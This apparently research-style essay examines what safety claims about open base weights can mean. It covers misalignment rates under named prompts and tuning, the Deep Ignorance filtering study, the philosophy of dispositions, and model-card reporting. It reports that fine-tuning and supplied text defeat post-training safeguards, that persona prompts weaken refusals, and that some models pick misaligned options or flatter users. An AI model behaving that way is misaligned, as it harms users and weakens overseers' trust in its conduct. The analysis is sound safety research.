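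Outsiders can currently check a claim about training data only if the developer publishes the corpus, as Ai2 does. Casper and colleagues describe early work on cryptographic records that would let a developer prove how it trained a model while keeping the details private. Until such methods are practical, most readers will have to trust the developer.

### A limit on what tuning does

Most companies that download base weights intend to tune them, so they would like to know how bad the result could get. A claim of this kind names a class of tuning, T, and sets a limit, b:

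r(w, c, t) ≤ b for every t in T

If T includes all possible tuning, the only safe value of b is 100%. The claim becomes informative when T is narrow, such as "up to ten million tokens of customer-service transcripts". Limiting T to "harmless" data would not be narrow enough, because tuning on chemistry lessons made Minder and colleagues' models answer many more harmful requests.

No one can run every tuning in the class T, so the evidence for a limit b comes from a sample. Suppose a tester draws 30 tunings at random from T and all 30 stay below b. If one tuning in ten exceeded b, the chance of 30 passes in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than a tenth of the tunings in T exceed b. This is much weaker than the claim that every tuning in T stays below b, and it doesn't rule out that someone searching for a tuning that exceeds b would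 find one.

Casper and colleagues find that developers of most leading open-weight models don't report such tests. As far as they know, gpt-oss was the only one whose developer had reported what hostile fine-tuning could do to it before release. Public tests of base weights after ordinary tuning would be cheaper and, for most users, more relevant.

### An ability the weights lack

The strongest existing evidence for a lasting claim about base weights concerns what a model doesn't know. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make models that lack knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered text and some on text with documents about the subject removed.

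The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. A less strict version rechecked the flagged midtraining documents with a small classifier and removed 5.0% of all midtraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to the dangerous kind. These tests can be misleading, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original question set, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran another version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.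 Their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear loss.

The filtered models' scores stayed low even when O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added in post-training had failed after less than a tenth as much training. Further training on Wikipedia articles didn't change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly disabled the post-training safeguard used for comparison.

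The filtered models still answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. One post-training safeguard helped prevent this, but none of the defences, alone or together, withstood a combination of supplied text and further training. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 300 million tokens isn't much in absolute terms. Their models were weak by current standards, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model could help with practical laboratory work.

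Later work suggests that the ignorance could last longer. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and both filtered it out and actively suppressed it during pretraining. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training on medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

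*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that an ability is completely absent, partly present or reliably present. Complete absence is the hardest to support, because a single success refutes it and repeated failures might only reflect bad prompts. *Deep Ignorance* supports a narrower claim that specifies c and t: the filtered weights do no better than chance on one demanding test, and their scores stay low through a stated amount of further training, as long as the prompt doesn't contain the answers.

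### Ignorance isn't alignment

*Deep Ignorance* makes a safety claim rather than an alignment claim. It gives a reason to expect less harm because the model lacks knowledge, but it leaves open what the model would do with the knowledge it has. A filtered base model asked for help with a weapon might still comply, but with instructions that don't work.

The two properties also seem to respond differently to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with those of teams that had filtered out toxic or generally harmful text. Those teams' models weren't reliably better at resisting harmful requests, and some were worse at resisting certain attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or compliance doesn't depend on particular facts, so a model can learn it from many kinds of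 text. This hypothesis fits the evidence so far. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also treats filtering out dangerous abilities and filtering out misalignment as separate aims.

Tice and colleagues' experiments illustrate the distinction, because they started their unfiltered model from a *Deep Ignorance* checkpoint. O'Brien and colleagues tested such models for knowledge of biology, and Tice and colleagues tested theirs for what an AI assistant would do in a dilemma. A reader who knew only the biology score could not have guessed the 45% misalignment rate. A company may well care more about the biology result, but it shouldn't substitute either result for the other.

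### Does the property belong to the weights?

A tendency to behave badly can be attributed to the weights even if it appears only with a certain prompt or after certain tuning, just as a glass is fragile even if it never breaks. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) begins with a simple definition: an object is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M were C to occur.

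The definition runs into trouble with a glass in thick packing material. The glass wouldn't break if someone struck it, yet it is still fragile. Philosophers say the packing "masks" the glass's disposition to break. A careful prompt can do the same for a base model by preventing some bad answers without changing the weights. Tuning is more like the heat treatment David Lewis mentions in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), which glass-blowers use to make a new joint less fragile. The treatment changes the glass itself, and tuning likewise produces a different set of weights.

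Lewis also held that exact duplicates have the same dispositions, as long as the same laws of nature apply to them. This fits weights well, since two copies of a file, run in the same way, will have the same rate of bad behaviour for any given context and tuning. In that sense the whole function r(w, c, t), with w fixed and c and t varying, is as much a property of the weights as fragility is of the glass.

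Whether a base model "behaves well for its users" depends on more than its weights, because one copy may run behind a company's careful prompts while an identical copy runs without any on a student's laptop. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that his key would lose its power to open his front door if someone replaced the lock, even though the key itself hadn't changed. Some philosophers reply that the key's only real disposition is to open locks of a certain shape. Others, such as Jennifer McKitrick, accept that some dispositions, like vulnerability, depend on an object's surroundings. On either view, a developer's tests of the weights before release can't cover surroundings that don't exist yet.

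Another proposal, by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, closely resembles a misalignment rate. They hold that a glass is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. One glass can be more fragile than another because it would break in more cases. But there is no obvious way to count or weight all the possible blows, or all the possible prompts. Testers can avoid this problem by listing the prompts they use and limiting their claim to those.

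### Chat models depend on the prompt too

All of this applies to chat models as well. Their refusals weaken when a prompt assigns them a nasty persona, and anyone who has the weights can tune the models. *EigenBench* (2025) roughly measured how much the prompt matters by combining five chat models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT 4.1, with five personas, such as "utilitarian" and "corporate", and scoring how well each combination's behaviour fitted a set of values. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores, and the model explained 21%. Those shares depend on the choice of personas, and tamer ones would presumably have mattered less. Still, if the prompt can matter that much, it seems unfair to require a stated context only for base models.

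The developer of a chat model names a default context and trains for it. When the developer calls the model aligned, people can take that to mean "in its own chat template, as released", just as they take "arsenic is poisonous" to mean poisonous to humans. The claim may be false, but there is a definite rate to check, and the developer adjusted the weights to lower it. Base weights have no such default, so a listener can't tell which context is meant.

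This difference comes from what developers do, and they could change it. A developer could publish base weights together with a recommended prompt and report the rate under that prompt. The claim would then be as testable as one about a chat model, but probably less useful, since many people download base weights because they don't want to use them as the developer recommends.

### Who can answer for each claim?

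Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people like to think of safety as a property of models partly because it would make responsibility simple. A company would be liable if and only if its guarantee failed. A vague claim of alignment can't simplify responsibility in this way, but the narrower claims can to some extent.

If a developer states a rate under named prompts, it is responsible for that rate, and outsiders can check it on their own computers. The rate doesn't cover other prompts. Only the developer can vouch for what the training data contained, at least until it publishes the corpus. If the claim is limited to a certain class of tuning, the developer is responsible for having tested that class, and a company that tunes the weights in some other way has to run its own test. If the developer claims that the model lacks an ability, it can vouch for how much further training it tried,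 but not for what someone might achieve with more.

One firm may tune a base model, a second may merge the result with another model, and a third may sell it. Casper and colleagues note that such long supply chains make it hard to determine who is accountable for harm. They also describe methods that infer from the weights alone which model descends from which. These methods could at least show where a badly behaved model came from.

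A developer that finds a mistake after releasing weights also has fewer ways to fix it. In 2025, after people found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss because it can't reach the copies people have already downloaded. The developer of a base model can correct the model card, but users may not read the correction.

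Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that outside groups lead testing for misuse, because a developer has little reason to look hard for misuse that it couldn't prevent. If it found any, it would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. Outside testing is easy to arrange for base weights, because outsiders have the same files as everybody else.

### What a model card could report

The model cards that Meta and Mistral AI have published for base weights contain little of this. The table shows what a more useful entry could look like. All the figures are invented.

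| What the developer reports | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Exact weights | Final base checkpoint, after midtraining, with a checksum that identifies the file |
| Prompts, printed in full | The bare request; plain "User" and "Assistant" labels; the same labels after a sentence introducing an AI assistant |
| Harmful requests | 1,000 requests, five sampled replies each. The model helps with 64%, 41% and 8% under the three prompts |
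| Other replies | Unwillingness, claims of inability and irrelevant text, counted separately for each prompt |
| The assistant's own conduct | Misaligned option chosen in 38% of dilemmas under the third prompt, where guessing would give 50% |
| Training data | Instruction data makes up 4% of midtraining; web text includes chatbot output; a safety filter removed 3% of documents |
| Behaviour after tuning | 30 ordinary instruction-tuning runs on public datasets. The model helps with between 2% and 15% of the harmful requests |
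| Missing abilities | Chance-level score on a named biology test, before and after a stated amount of further training |
| Not tested | Languages other than English, use of tools, deliberate attempts to remove safeguards |

Testing the untuned weights would cost very little compared with training the model, and the 30 tuning runs would cost somewhat more. Including the last row would cost nothing and would keep readers from mistaking a missing test for a good result.
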